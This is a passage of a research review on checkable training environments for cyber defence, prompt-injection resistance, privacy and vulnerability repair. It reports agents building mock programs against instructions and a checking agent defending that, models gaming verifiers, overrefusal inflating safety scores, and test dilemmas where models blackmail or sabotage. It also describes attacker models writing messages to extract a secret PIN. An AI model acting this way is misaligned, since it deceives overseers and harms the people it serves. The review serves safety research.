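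Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trident* that learned defenders had been tested almost exclusively against scripted attackers. They used GRPO to train a language model with 7 billion parameters to plan attacks in the simulators CAGE Challenge 4 and CyberWheel, producing a separate attacker for each defender. A program calculated the reward from the simulator's logs.

On average, the four CAGE defenders lost about seven times as many points to these attackers as to the standard one. The CyberWheel defender lost more than 99 percent of its reward.

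It is less clear how much of this came from adapting to each defender's weaknesses. Rice and colleagues wrote a harsher attacker by hand, using the format of Trident's attack plans but no training, and it increased the losses of KEEP and H-MARL about sixfold. A conventional reinforcement-learning attacker in the *Trident* experiments did adapt to each CAGE defender, but it raised losses by only 36 percent on average. The standard attacker may just be mild. Either way, a good score against it is weak evidence of how well a defender would cope with a determined human.

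These results also come from simulators. They show that the defenders are fragile under the simulators' rules, which is a serious problem, but they do not show that the same attacks would work on a real network.

### From the simulator to running machines

A trained model can fail even when it is only moved to another simulator. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tested this in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* with simulated attackers trained in CyberWheel. They translated each simulator's states and actions into a shared set of attack stages so the attackers could run in other simulators without retraining. One attacker won 99.1 percent of its runs in CyberWheel but only 47.4 percent in a fairly similar simulator. In a less similar one, translation alone produced no wins in 20 runs. Adding a learned adjustment to the state descriptions raised this to 20 out of 20, so the attacker's strategy still worked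 once it received the states in a form it could use.

Results on real software are rarer. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites transfer experiments in which success fell as low as 66 percent when defenders moved from simulation to emulation. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test, in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained defenders in a simulator, then tested them on a network of 37 virtual machines that an automated attacker tried to take over for two hours at a time.

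The defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Both actions added to a running penalty, as did every machine the attacker captured. One defender trained on perfect alerts, and another trained with 1 percent false alerts and 1 percent missed ones. The researchers compared both with a simple rule that reacted to every alert, with doing nothing, and with five people experienced in analysing logs.

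The table shows the average cost with simulated users on the network. The exploring attacker roamed widely, while the targeted one headed for a particular machine.

| Defender | Cost against exploring attacker | Cost against targeted attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained on perfect alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Trained on imperfect alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
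| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The defender trained on perfect alerts did worse than the simple rule, while the one trained on imperfect alerts did better, so this one simulator setting determined whether training was worthwhile. Even the imperfect alerts were optimistic, since the real network produced false alerts at a rate of about 3.3 percent when users were present. Adding users raised the better defender's penalty against the targeted attacker by about 80 percent, mostly because the defender shut down or isolated machines unnecessarily.

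Doing nothing scored better than any automated defence against the targeted attacker, because that attacker captured few valuable machines and the scoring penalized interruptions heavily. People did far better than the trained defenders, but only two people faced the exploring attacker and only three faced the targeted one.

The test shows that some of what a defender learns in simulation carries over to real software, but Nyberg and colleagues consider their approach far from practical. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a defender trained by reinforcement learning to respond to attacks on a live network.

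### A terminal played by a language model

A language model can produce plausible output for almost any command typed into a Linux terminal, whereas nobody could write rules for them all. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to recreate CTF challenges whose original systems were no longer available. Organisers often take these systems offline after a contest, but competitors' written solutions, called write-ups, remain public.

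The researchers collected 6,188 write-ups and gave two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 different roles. One played the competitor and received only the challenge, while the other played the terminal and had the write-up and the flag. The terminal copy made up the output of each command instead of running it, and could add a short hint when the competitor was stuck. Without hints, the competitor struggled to find flags.

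Cyber-Zero kept an attempt if the competitor found the correct flag, the format was right, and a language model judged the attempt consistent with the write-up. It then trained other models to imitate 9,464 of these attempts. It used the checks to select training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

The final tests used real challenges with working software. The largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, raised its average success rate across three test sets from 22.0 to 33.4 percent, a gain of 11.4 points. In the abstract of the later conference version, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the largest gain as 13.1 points. On Cybench, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 5.0 to 17.5 percent, only five more challenges out of 40.

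These gains are real, but a matching flag in Cyber-Zero's training data is weak evidence that an attempt was sound. In CTF-Dojo, which ran its challenges, a model could get the flag only by issuing commands that worked. In Cyber-Zero, the model simulating the terminal had the flag and could print it after a command that would have failed on a real machine. It could also reject a valid approach that the write-up didn't mention. The model that compared attempts with write-ups may have caught some of these errors, but it had no real output to check them against.

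Training by imitation can probably tolerate such errors because many copied habits, such as inspecting a file before attacking it, are useful anyway. Reinforcement learning would be riskier because it would favour any kind of faulty command that the terminal model reliably accepted. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) nevertheless proposes reinforcement learning with simulated feedback, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to predict a terminal's next output.

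### How accurate the invented output is

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately language models simulate ordinary software tools. Seven leading models received the complete state of an environment, an action and the code that performs it, and had to predict both the tool's return message and the new state. A program compared their predictions with the results of running the code.

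When an action changed nothing, the models predicted the state correctly at least 97 percent of the time. Accuracy fell sharply when several items changed. For actions with three to six changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the message correctly in 76.5 percent of cases but the new state in only 8.5 percent. A model in training would receive a convincing reply with no sign that the underlying record was wrong. A verifier that later inspected the record could accept a failed attempt or reject a successful one.

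These figures probably overstate the problem for some uses. The comparison required an exact match, the models answered without extended reasoning, and none of the tasks tested attacks. Specialised training also helps. Liu and colleagues trained a small model that predicted states better than all seven leading models. But *MLE-World* (2026) trained a model to predict the terminal output of machine-learning programs, and that model reached only about 63 percent agreement with the real output.

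*From Word to World* (2025) uses a more direct test of whether simulated successes are genuine. It takes the actions from simulated attempts, replays them in the real environment and calculates

consistency ratio = success rate when replayed / success rate when acting in the real environment from the start.

If a model succeeds in 50 percent of real attempts, and 40 percent of its simulated attempts succeed when replayed, the ratio is 0.8. But the test requires a working copy of the real environment, which Cyber-Zero was designed to do without.

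### Cost, safety and fidelity

The main advantage of a rule-based simulator is speed. Nyberg and colleagues trained their defenders on 2 million simulated steps. Their network of virtual machines allowed one step every 30 seconds, so the same amount of training on a single copy would have taken almost two years. Simulating each step with a language model takes more computing power than using a set of rules, but researchers don't have to rebuild each system.

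Simulation is also safe because there is no real machine to damage. In CybORG, an exploit is an action with a set chance of success, and neither attacker nor defender handles working attack code, so success there is no evidence that a model could write such code. Cyber-Zero's targets were also simulated, but its models learned to type commands that work on real systems. Emulation gives better evidence because the software runs, although a mistake in isolating it could let attacks reach other people's systems.

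*FOE-Dreamer* collects experience from an emulated network with real software, learns to predict that network's behaviour, and trains a defender mostly on those predictions. This reduces the time spent running the real software, but the defender can still learn from wrong predictions. Hicks and colleagues recommend comparing a simulator's observations, available actions, state changes and rewards with those of real or emulated systems. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* (2024) notes that CybORG's designers originally described an emulator in which users could replicate its scenarios, but the public release contains only the simulator. Researchers who want to compare the simulator with an emulated network therefore have to build that network themselves.

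## Checking safe behaviour with a program

Checking safe behaviour can be much simpler than simulating a network, because the evidence is often a single reply. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) describes a training set that OpenAI built from simple rules, such as never revealing a certain four-digit number. Each task states a rule in a trusted message, and another model then writes a less trusted message that tries to get the model being trained to break it. A short Python program checks whether the reply still obeys the rule. Rules such as avoiding the word "matrix" hardly matter in themselves, but a model that learns to follow them under pressure might also follow important ones.

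### The priority rule as sets of replies

OpenAI ranks four sources of instructions from most to least trusted: the system message from the company that provides the model, the developer of an application, the user, and tools, which return material such as web pages.

Guo and colleagues express this ranking with sets. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions from source i, counting from the most trusted. The allowed replies are then

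Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A less trusted source can therefore narrow the choice of replies but never widen it. The table works through a made-up conversation.

| Source | Instruction | Compatible with the rules above it? | Replies still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Never reveal the PIN 4667 | Yes | Any without 4667 |
| Developer | Answer in one sentence | Yes | One sentence without 4667 |
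| User | Tell me the PIN | No | No change |
| Tool | Write three paragraphs | No | No change |

The rule doesn't require the model to refuse. Any single sentence without the number is allowed, whether it is an apology or a joke.

Taken literally, the formula is too strict on mixed requests. If the user asks for the PIN and a recipe in one message, no allowed reply satisfies both, so the model would have to ignore the recipe request too. In their text, Guo and colleagues explain that the model should ignore only the conflicting instructions, which is the more sensible reading.

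### Simple tasks, fixed verifiers and variety

Suppose a trusted message asks for a poem of exactly 200 words, a user asks for a longer one, and the model writes 207 words. It may have obeyed the user or miscounted. Guo and colleagues therefore chose tasks so easy that a failure nearly always means the model followed the wrong source. The tasks also have to stay easy under attack, because otherwise an attacker could make the model fail by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words.

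The researchers also required a Python verifier that stays valid whatever the attacker writes, so they allowed attacks only in less trusted messages. The standard for correct behaviour then depends only on the trusted message, which the attacker can't change, so the researchers can write the verifier in advance.

A judging model is less dependable here because it also reads the attack. In one of the paper's examples, the system message asked for a one-word label in lower case, and a less trusted message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly replied "positive", but the judge ruled that the attacker had succeeded, a mistake that a program comparing two strings would not make.

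Even a ban on one word needs an exact definition. In another example from the paper, a model that may not write "pixel" writes "picture element" instead, but later mentions "pixels per inch". A program that searches for the letters "pixel" would reject this reply, while one that compares whole words would accept it.

The remaining requirement was variety. If every task involved a secret, a model could earn full marks by refusing whenever it saw a password. The training set therefore has four families of tasks:

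- Single-constraint tasks have one rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or replying in JSON, a structured data format.
- Multi-constraint tasks combine two to six of these rules.
- Input-conditioned tasks ask the model to extract something from an untrusted message, such as the last city it mentions, and report it in a fixed format. The model has to read the message without obeying it.
- Anti-overrefusal tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure.

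### Keeping a PIN secret

In one task, the system message gives the model a secret PIN and forbids it to reveal the number. The user's message starts blank, and an attacking model without safety guardrails fills it in. The attacker tests its draft on the current version of the model being trained, sees the verifier's result, and can revise the message until it runs out of tries.

The final message goes into the task, and the verifier checks several of the model's replies for the PIN. The attacker tests its messages on an improving opponent, so they get harder to resist even though the attacker's parameters never change.

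Only the exact four digits count as a leak, so a reply that spells the PIN out in words would pass. Passing it is correct under the rules of the task but would be a false accept if the goal were secrecy.

A model that refuses every request would also earn full marks on this task. The counterpart task keeps the same system message, but the user asks for a made-up four-digit PIN for testing. The attacker rewrites this request to sound like an attempt to get the secret, without changing its meaning. It looks for wording that a cautious model will get wrong and a model without safeguards will get right. This goal discourages the attacker from turning the request into a truly forbidden one.

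A model that always invented a PIN would pass both of these tasks. To catch this, other tasks in the family state that the password isn't confidential, so the model has to give the real one. The table shows how three fixed habits would score.

| Habit | Secret PIN, user asks for it | Secret PIN, user wants a made-up one | PIN not secret, user asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the real PIN | Fail | Fail | Pass |
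| Always refuses | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Always invents a PIN | Pass | Pass | Fail |

To pass all three, the model has to work out what the system message actually forbids.

### Gains and costs

OpenAI used these tasks to train GPT-5-Mini and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. In the table, robustness is the share of conflicts in which the model followed the more trusted instructions.

| Measure | Before | After |
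|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Resistance to prompt injection, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The result with human attackers is probably the most convincing, because they could adapt. OpenAI recruited 127 people and usually offered a $510 bounty for each model and task type, split among the successful attackers. They averaged 52 attempts per task against the new model and 33 against the old one, but still succeeded much less often against the new model.

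A more persistent attacker can still make progress. Guo and colleagues reversed the reward and used it to train an attacking model against a frozen GPT-5-Mini-R. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose gradually throughout training.

The model also became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, even though the researchers had mixed in other tasks to prevent this. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the lower win rate and preference score under the heading "No capability regressions". That heading fits the science and mathematics scores, which held steady, but not these two. A five-point loss in win rate may be acceptable for a model that handles untrusted web pages.

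Guo and colleagues also repeated the training without the anti-overrefusal tasks.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Harmless requests handled correctly | Safety | Helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four families | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without anti-overrefusal tasks | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |

The model in the bottom row scores better on robustness and safety, the two measures a safety team would probably check first, partly because it refused requests it should have answered. Other researchers guard against such refusals in the reward itself. For example, *Self-ReSET* (2026) rewards a reply only if it is safe and isn't a refusal.

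### Reusing verifiers for formatting rules

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) had already built a similar training set, VerIH, with less effort. It took 7,192 tasks that already had verifiers from the instruction-following data of *Tulu 3*, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with the system message.

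In one task, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the user asks for a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal. The rewritten request adds that the answer should avoid special formatting. The correct reply still has at least eight highlighted sections, so the old verifier can check it. A plain refusal would fail because it has no highlighted sections.

The trained model reasons about how the two messages relate before answering. On a separate test of conflicting instructions, Qwen3-8B improved from 46.5 to 63.5 percent. The baseline already included a prompt telling the model to think about the conflict, so this gain came from training. For the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the prompt alone raised the score from 71.1 to 91.0 percent, and training added only 1.5 points. The larger model apparently already had most of the skill and needed the prompt to use it.

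VerIH contains no safety tasks, but Zheng and colleagues put safety rules in the system message and tested models trained on VerIH with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around such rules. After training, Qwen3-8B complied with 41 percent of harmful requests, down from 64 percent. Its compliance with harmless requests fell only from 99.2 to 97.6 percent.

When the researchers switched off reasoning during training, harmful compliance fell further, to 28 percent, but the model answered only 78 percent of the harmless requests. Overrefusal had again made the safety score look better. By contrast, one small model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, became much more helpful with legitimate requests on a prompt-injection test, but the attack success rate rose from 39.5 to 57.9 percent.

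Guo and colleagues criticise VerIH because its attacks are fixed and many of its tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to the conflict. They also think it is more likely to lead to overrefusal. Zheng and colleagues' results only weakly support the overrefusal criticism, at least for models that reasoned during training.

### Privacy as a list of keywords

An assistant that books a medical appointment should pass on the patient's name but not their insurance details. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) used about 700 synthetic examples to train models to make this distinction. Contextual integrity is the theory that information should flow only in ways that suit the situation.

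GPT-4 wrote the scenarios and extracted two lists of keywords for each, one of details the task requires and one of details the assistant should withhold. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation that includes this work, gives the reward as

R = (required keywords present / all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present / all restricted keywords),

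or −1 if the reply has the wrong format. A reply with every required keyword and no restricted ones scores 1. Sharing everything scores 0, and so does a correctly formatted refusal, so neither shortcut pays.

The training also reduced Qwen2.5-7B's leaks on PrivacyLens, an existing test of leaks by assistants that use tools, from 50.3 to 33.7 percent of cases, and the model remained about as helpful. Llama-3.1-8B, which leaked much less to begin with, did not improve. According to Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, prompting a Mistral model to reason about privacy cut its leaks about as much as training did, but its helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3, while the trained version scored 1.84.

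Keyword matching only roughly detects disclosures. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) found contradictory lists in 37 of the 729 examples. In one hotel booking, "250 attendees" was both required and restricted. About a tenth of the restricted entries had four characters or fewer, such as "john" or "202", so they could match unrelated text. A model can also avoid a match by paraphrasing the private detail, a problem that *Need to Know* (2026) likewise identifies in rewards with a single matching rule.

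Tamber and colleagues then trained models with the keyword reward and compared them with models trained on verdicts from a judging model. The judge's input included people's notes on which details two sample replies had leaked or wrongly left out.

| Model | Reward | Leaks private details | Omits needed details | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
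| Qwen3-8B | Keywords | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Judge with human notes | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | No training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Keywords | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Judge with human notes | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The keyword reward reduced leaks, but both models also withheld more of what the recipient needed. The comparison is somewhat biased towards training with human notes, because each reward had its own training data and judges given similar notes scored the final test. Still, the result for Nemotron is hard to dismiss, since training with the human notes improved it on all three measures.

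### From narrow tasks to broad conduct

None of this training would be worth much if models learned only to guard PINs and format JSON. OpenAI argues that they learn something more general. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Jailbreaks, leaks of private information and prompt injections succeed because the model follows a less trusted instruction instead of a more trusted one.
2. Resolving such a conflict takes the same skill whatever the instructions are about.
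3. On easy and varied tasks, a model can earn consistently high rewards only by using this skill.
4. Training therefore strengthens the skill itself, not a habit that works only for passwords or formatting.
5. In real use, somebody writes the safety policy into a trusted message, and a model with the skill will follow it.

The experiments support much of this. Some of the 16 benchmarks are close to the training tasks, including two games about extracting passwords, so gains on those show little about general conduct. But GPT-5-Mini-R improved from 83 to 95 percent on long conversations in which a user contradicted the developer, and it handled real safety-sensitive requests better. Both look very different from a task involving a four-digit PIN. The transfer from VerIH to jailbreaks is independent evidence of the same effect.

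The skill may be less uniform than the argument requires. In conversations where the developer contradicted the system message, GPT-5-Mini-R scored 86 percent both before and after training. If the model had learned one general rule about trust, it should have improved there too.

The argument also depends on the trusted message containing a good policy. Unsafe behaviour fell to 0.7 percent in tests that supplied one. More importantly, some failures involve no conflict between sources, and for these the first premise is false. A trusted message may give the model a goal that it can reach by doing something terrible. Following the most trusted source would not prevent this and could encourage it.

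Anthropic studied this type of failure in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could protect its goals by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22 to 15 percent.

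The rate fell much further, to about 3 percent, when the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data. However, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues regard such training as risky because it can hide a problem from the test without removing it.

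A quite different dataset worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model has nothing to gain. This dataset matched the best test result with about 1/28 as much text and gave the best overall result on the audits.

These findings mostly concern a different comparison from OpenAI's, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Kutasov and colleagues found that training transferred poorly from data that closely resembled the test and well from data that didn't. IH-Challenge is also unlike the safety conversations on which GPT-5-Mini-R improved. Both groups agree that variety helps. When Kutasov and colleagues added unused tools and more complicated system messages to ordinary safety tasks, reinforcement learning reduced misbehaviour on the dilemmas faster.

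The choice of training data seems to matter more for transfer than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a program as the verifier. Kutasov and colleagues mostly trained models to imitate good answers, but they mention similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues also trained one model by imitation on VerIH, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. It matched the reinforcement-learning version on conflicts and prompt injection, although its mathematics score fell by about seven points.

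OpenAI has still not met the standard of evidence set by the *Teaching Claude Why* results. Guo and colleagues did not report a broad audit of how GPT-5-Mini-R behaves when no instruction covers the situation, or when the trusted instruction is itself the problem. Their results make a good case that narrow tasks teach a model to follow written rules more reliably, but don't yet show that such tasks teach it to behave well without written rules.

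### Why jailbreaks are missing

Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training set because a Python program can't grade them objectively. A successful jailbreak produces harmful help, which has no fixed wording. A reply may refuse in its first sentence and give dangerous details in its second. Another may repeat facts from a school textbook, and a program that searches for alarming words would reject it.

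Researchers who want to train on such requests directly usually rely on a judging model instead. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe their rewards for harmful requests as verifiable, but a language model assigns all four. It scores whether the trained model's reasoning considers safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of malicious content, whether they agree with each other, and whether the answer offers useful alternatives. A different language model writes guidelines for each request, such as a list of harmful content to look for.

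Honesty is difficult to check for a related reason. In the PIN task, a model that says "the PIN is 1234" passes even though it has lied to the user. A program can catch a false statement only if the environment records the truth. Muzsai and colleagues had such a record, so they could deduct reward when a model made up the output of code it had never run. No comparable record shows whether a model believes its own account of why it made a decision.

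People may disagree about whether a behaviour is harmful or violates privacy. In the *PrivacyAlign* study, pairs of annotators agreed only 78 percent of the time on whether a reply leaked sensitive information. Better code can't resolve such disagreements, because somebody first has to decide whose judgment the program should reproduce.

The evidence for transfer has the same problem, because many of the tests least like IH-Challenge's own tasks are ones no program can grade, so they rely on judging models. This is less risky than using a judge as the reward, since GPT-5-Mini-R never trained against those judges and could not learn their mistakes. But part of the case for training on checkable tasks still depends on verdicts that OpenAI considered too unreliable to train on.

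## Producing valid tasks in large numbers

A generator can produce an almost unlimited number of instruction conflicts like those in IH-Challenge, because each one takes only a few lines of text. A security task needs real software with a flaw, an input that triggers the flaw and, if the task is to repair the flaw, tests of normal behaviour. These parts take a lot of work to assemble, and a mistake in any of them can make the verdict wrong.

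### Why security tasks are scarce

Reinforcement learning uses up tasks quickly. *MiMo-V2.6* used 1,568 tasks per training step, with 16 attempts at each. Security tasks made up 4 percent of these, or about 63 per step. Trainers also need new tasks to replace those the model has learned to solve every time.

Public records of flaws are a plentiful source of tasks, but they are often incomplete. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) puts the number recorded in 2025 alone at more than 40,000. These records exist to warn administrators to update, and they often lack the vulnerable code, the setup instructions and a working PoV, which the finders may keep confidential. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 43 people spent 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, almost ten hours per flaw.

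*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) notes that many older flaws come from systems such as Ubuntu 16.04, on which current AI agents cannot run without extra work. It is also hard to prepare tests that cover enough of the code around each flaw.

OSS-Fuzz avoids much of this work because the flaws it finds come with a build setup and a crashing input. But most are memory errors in C and C++, so a model trained only on them would encounter few flaws in websites or access control.

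### Rebuilding disclosed flaws

Ullah and colleagues automated the rebuilding with CVE-Genie, a group of language-model agents. The first part collects the source code and the published information. The others set up the vulnerable version, write a PoV and write a verifier for the PoV. Separate "critic" agents look for mistakes in all three.

In one case, the flaw made a library for reading database queries stop with a particular error. The first verifier searched the output for the name of that error, so a script that only printed the name would have passed. After the critic objected, the agent wrote a verifier that confirmed the library's version and checked that the error came from the library's own code.

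CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 flaws, or 51 percent, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. The reproduced flaws covered 22 programming languages, and 231 of the flaws had no public proof of vulnerability. The success rate was 73 percent for libraries, 45 percent for web applications and 18 percent for desktop applications, so a training set built this way will contain too much software that is easy to install.

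The 51 percent may also be too high, because CVE-Genie's own agents decided which reproductions counted. In a test on 15 flaws that the full system could reproduce, removing the critics left eight correct reproductions. The other seven were apparently false, which would explain the reported 47 percent increase in the rate of false reproductions.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of success by hand in *CVE-Factory*. Their system turns a published flaw into a complete repair task, with a working environment, tests, a reference fix and a description written like a user's bug report. The security test must fail before the fix and pass after it, and the functional test must pass both times.

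CVE-Factory reported success on 499 of 554 flaws published between May and December 2025. The researchers then rejected 187 of the 499, more than a third, for the following reasons.

| Fault found by hand | Tasks |
|---|---|
| A made-up program stood in for the real software | 94 |
| The test searched the source code instead of running an attack | 51 |
| The environment contained the fix | 24 |
| The reference fix was invalid | 8 |
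| The test bypassed the part that users interact with | 5 |
| The test was invalid | 5 |

All 187 had passed the automatic checks. The agents wrote the environment, the tests and the fix, so these parts could be consistent with one another and still be only loosely related to the published flaw. Agents in CVE-Genie also built mock programs when the real setup failed.

The agents built mock programs even though their instructions forbade it. In one task, the first agent chose a mock because the real program was "too complex", and the later agents accepted that choice. The final checking agent sometimes defended such decisions. Luo and colleagues later told a judging model to ignore the earlier agents' justifications. After further changes to its instructions, its judgments matched those of human reviewers on all 500 flaws in a test. In 42 of the 94 mock cases, however, the original software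 was no longer available, so no agent could have used the real program.

The system produced verified tasks for 312 of the 554 flaws, or 56 percent. Luo and colleagues report a success rate of 66.2 percent, which excludes flaws that nobody could have reproduced. Since 312 is 66.2 percent of 471, they apparently also excluded 41 failures caused by network trouble and the system's own scripts for reading test results. Both rates come from a favourable sample, because the researchers preferred flaws with public attacks or patches and filtered out those that needed special hardware.

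### How the rebuilt tasks compare with experts' work

Luo and colleagues also used CVE-Factory to build tasks for 215 flaws from PatchEval, for which security experts had already made tasks. CVE-Factory's fixes passed the experts' tests in the experts' environments 95 percent of the time, and the experts' fixes passed CVE-Factory's tests in its environments 96 percent of the time. CVE-Factory took an average of 48 minutes per flaw, compared with 5 to 24 hours for an expert.

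The 96 percent excludes cases where CVE-Factory's tests were stricter than the experts'. One such case involved a library that makes text safe to pass to a command line. The official fix repaired only the Unix code, and CVE-Factory's tests exposed the same flaw in the Windows code.

CVE-Factory's tests matched the experts' work less well, giving the expected result on the experts' unrepaired environments in only 55 percent of cases. Luo and colleagues attribute the rest to stricter standards and to tests that need the complete system running. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the fixes and environments but weaker evidence for the tests, which would supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

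The researchers then produced more than 1,000 tasks and trained Qwen3-32B to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's attempts at them. They tested it on PatchEval, on general terminal tasks from Terminal-Bench, and on LiveCVEBench, a set of 190 verified repair tasks that they plan to keep updating.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | LiveCVEBench | PatchEval | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 5.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |
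| 4,000 attempts at general terminal tasks | 21.7% | 14.6% | 27.5% |
| 4,000 attempts at CVE-Factory tasks | 35.8% | 23.6% | 28.8% |

The general tasks alone produced about half of the gain on LiveCVEBench, probably because the model had lacked skill at working in a terminal. Before training, it took about 16 steps per task and submitted fixes without testing them, whereas afterwards it took about 58 and ran tests. The security tasks still added 14 points on LiveCVEBench and 9 on PatchEval, which is good evidence that they taught something more specific.

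Luo and colleagues did not use the tasks for reinforcement learning, because keeping thousands of environments running would have been too expensive. Faulty tasks probably also do less harm in imitation learning, as with Cyber-Zero's invented terminal output.

### Planting flaws in sound code

The number of disclosed flaws limits how many can be rebuilt. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by inserting known types of flaw into sound open-source programs, so that models can learn to repair the flaws. The team includes researchers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

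Researchers already create ordinary bugs this way. SWE-smith, a system for producing software-repair tasks, accepts a planted bug if the bug makes one of the project's tests fail. CyberForge instead requires the altered program to pass every test. Developers would soon notice a flaw that broke normal use, so most vulnerabilities that reach users are ones the tests miss.

A harmless change would pass every test too, so CyberForge's second rule requires a PoV that triggers the flaw in the altered program but not in the original. The table shows how the two rules treat different changes.

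| Result of the change | Project's tests | PoV triggers on altered program | PoV triggers on original | Valid ordinary bug | Valid security flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a common feature | Fail | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Does no harm | Pass | No | No | No | No |
| Adds a hidden flaw | Pass | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Does no harm, but the PoV finds an older flaw | Pass | Yes | Yes | No | No |

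This is a differential check like CyberGym's, but the two versions differ only in the planted change, so it avoids the unrelated changes that can mislead CyberGym's verifier. Undoing the planted change completely repairs the planted flaw.

The first condition depends on how good the project's tests are. Lbath and colleagues accepted only projects whose tests all passed, with identical results over five runs, but some of these projects have very few tests. A number-conversion library with nine tests contributed 39 flaws. A single listed test may contain many checks, but passing nine tests is fairly weak evidence that a flaw would escape notice.

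Most candidates failed the second condition. In one experiment, where a model made each change in a single pass, 68.2 percent of the results compiled and passed the tests, but none met the second condition. Overall, 16,172 attempts produced 1,034 validated flaws in 80 projects, a yield of 6.4 percent.

The low yield matters little because each attempt is cheap. Lbath and colleagues estimate that each validated flaw costs $0.42 at commercial prices for running the model, or $0.25 for electricity alone. The table compares the three sources.

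| Source | Yield | Cost or time | Origin of the flaw | Public information that could reveal the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Genie | 428 of 841 (51%) | $2.77 per flaw | Disclosed flaw | Published fix, if there is one |
| CVE-Factory | 312 of 554 (56%), checked by hand | 48 minutes per flaw | Disclosed flaw | Published fix |
| CyberForge | 1,034 of 16,172 attempts (6%) | $0.42 per valid flaw | Planted flaw | Original source code |

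### Learning repair from planted flaws

Lbath and colleagues had two teacher models, each at least as strong as the models being trained, attempt the tasks, and then trained three sizes of Gemma 4 to imitate the successful attempts. The main test was SEC-bench, with 150 real flaws in C and C++ programs. Training raised the repair rate of the largest model, which has 31 billion parameters, from 58.0 percent (87 repairs) to 72.7 percent (109 repairs). Its teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 74.0 percent.

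The same model also improved from 58.0 to 64.7 percent when it was trained to imitate only its own successful attempts. This suggests that the tasks are useful even without a stronger teacher. This training is also closer to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own successes, although Lbath and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning.

With GPT-5.4-mini as teacher, the 12-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 8.7 to 16.7 percent, mostly because it learned to check its work. It ran a test after editing the code in 20.7 percent of tasks before training and 82.7 percent afterwards. Its success rate on the tasks where it checked hardly changed. The largest model already checked its work in most tasks, so its gain came from better repairs.

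Training on more attempts also raised the score. With Gemma 4 31B as teacher, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 3.6 percent after training on 220 attempts, which was worse than before training. It scored 12.1 percent with 440 attempts and 16.0 percent with 880.

On PatchEval, whose programs are in Go, JavaScript and Python, the largest model improved only from 12.2 to 14.8 percent on the strict measure. The 12-billion-parameter model gained more, from 3.9 to 12.8 percent. Since all the planted flaws were in C and C++, some of the skill must carry over between languages.

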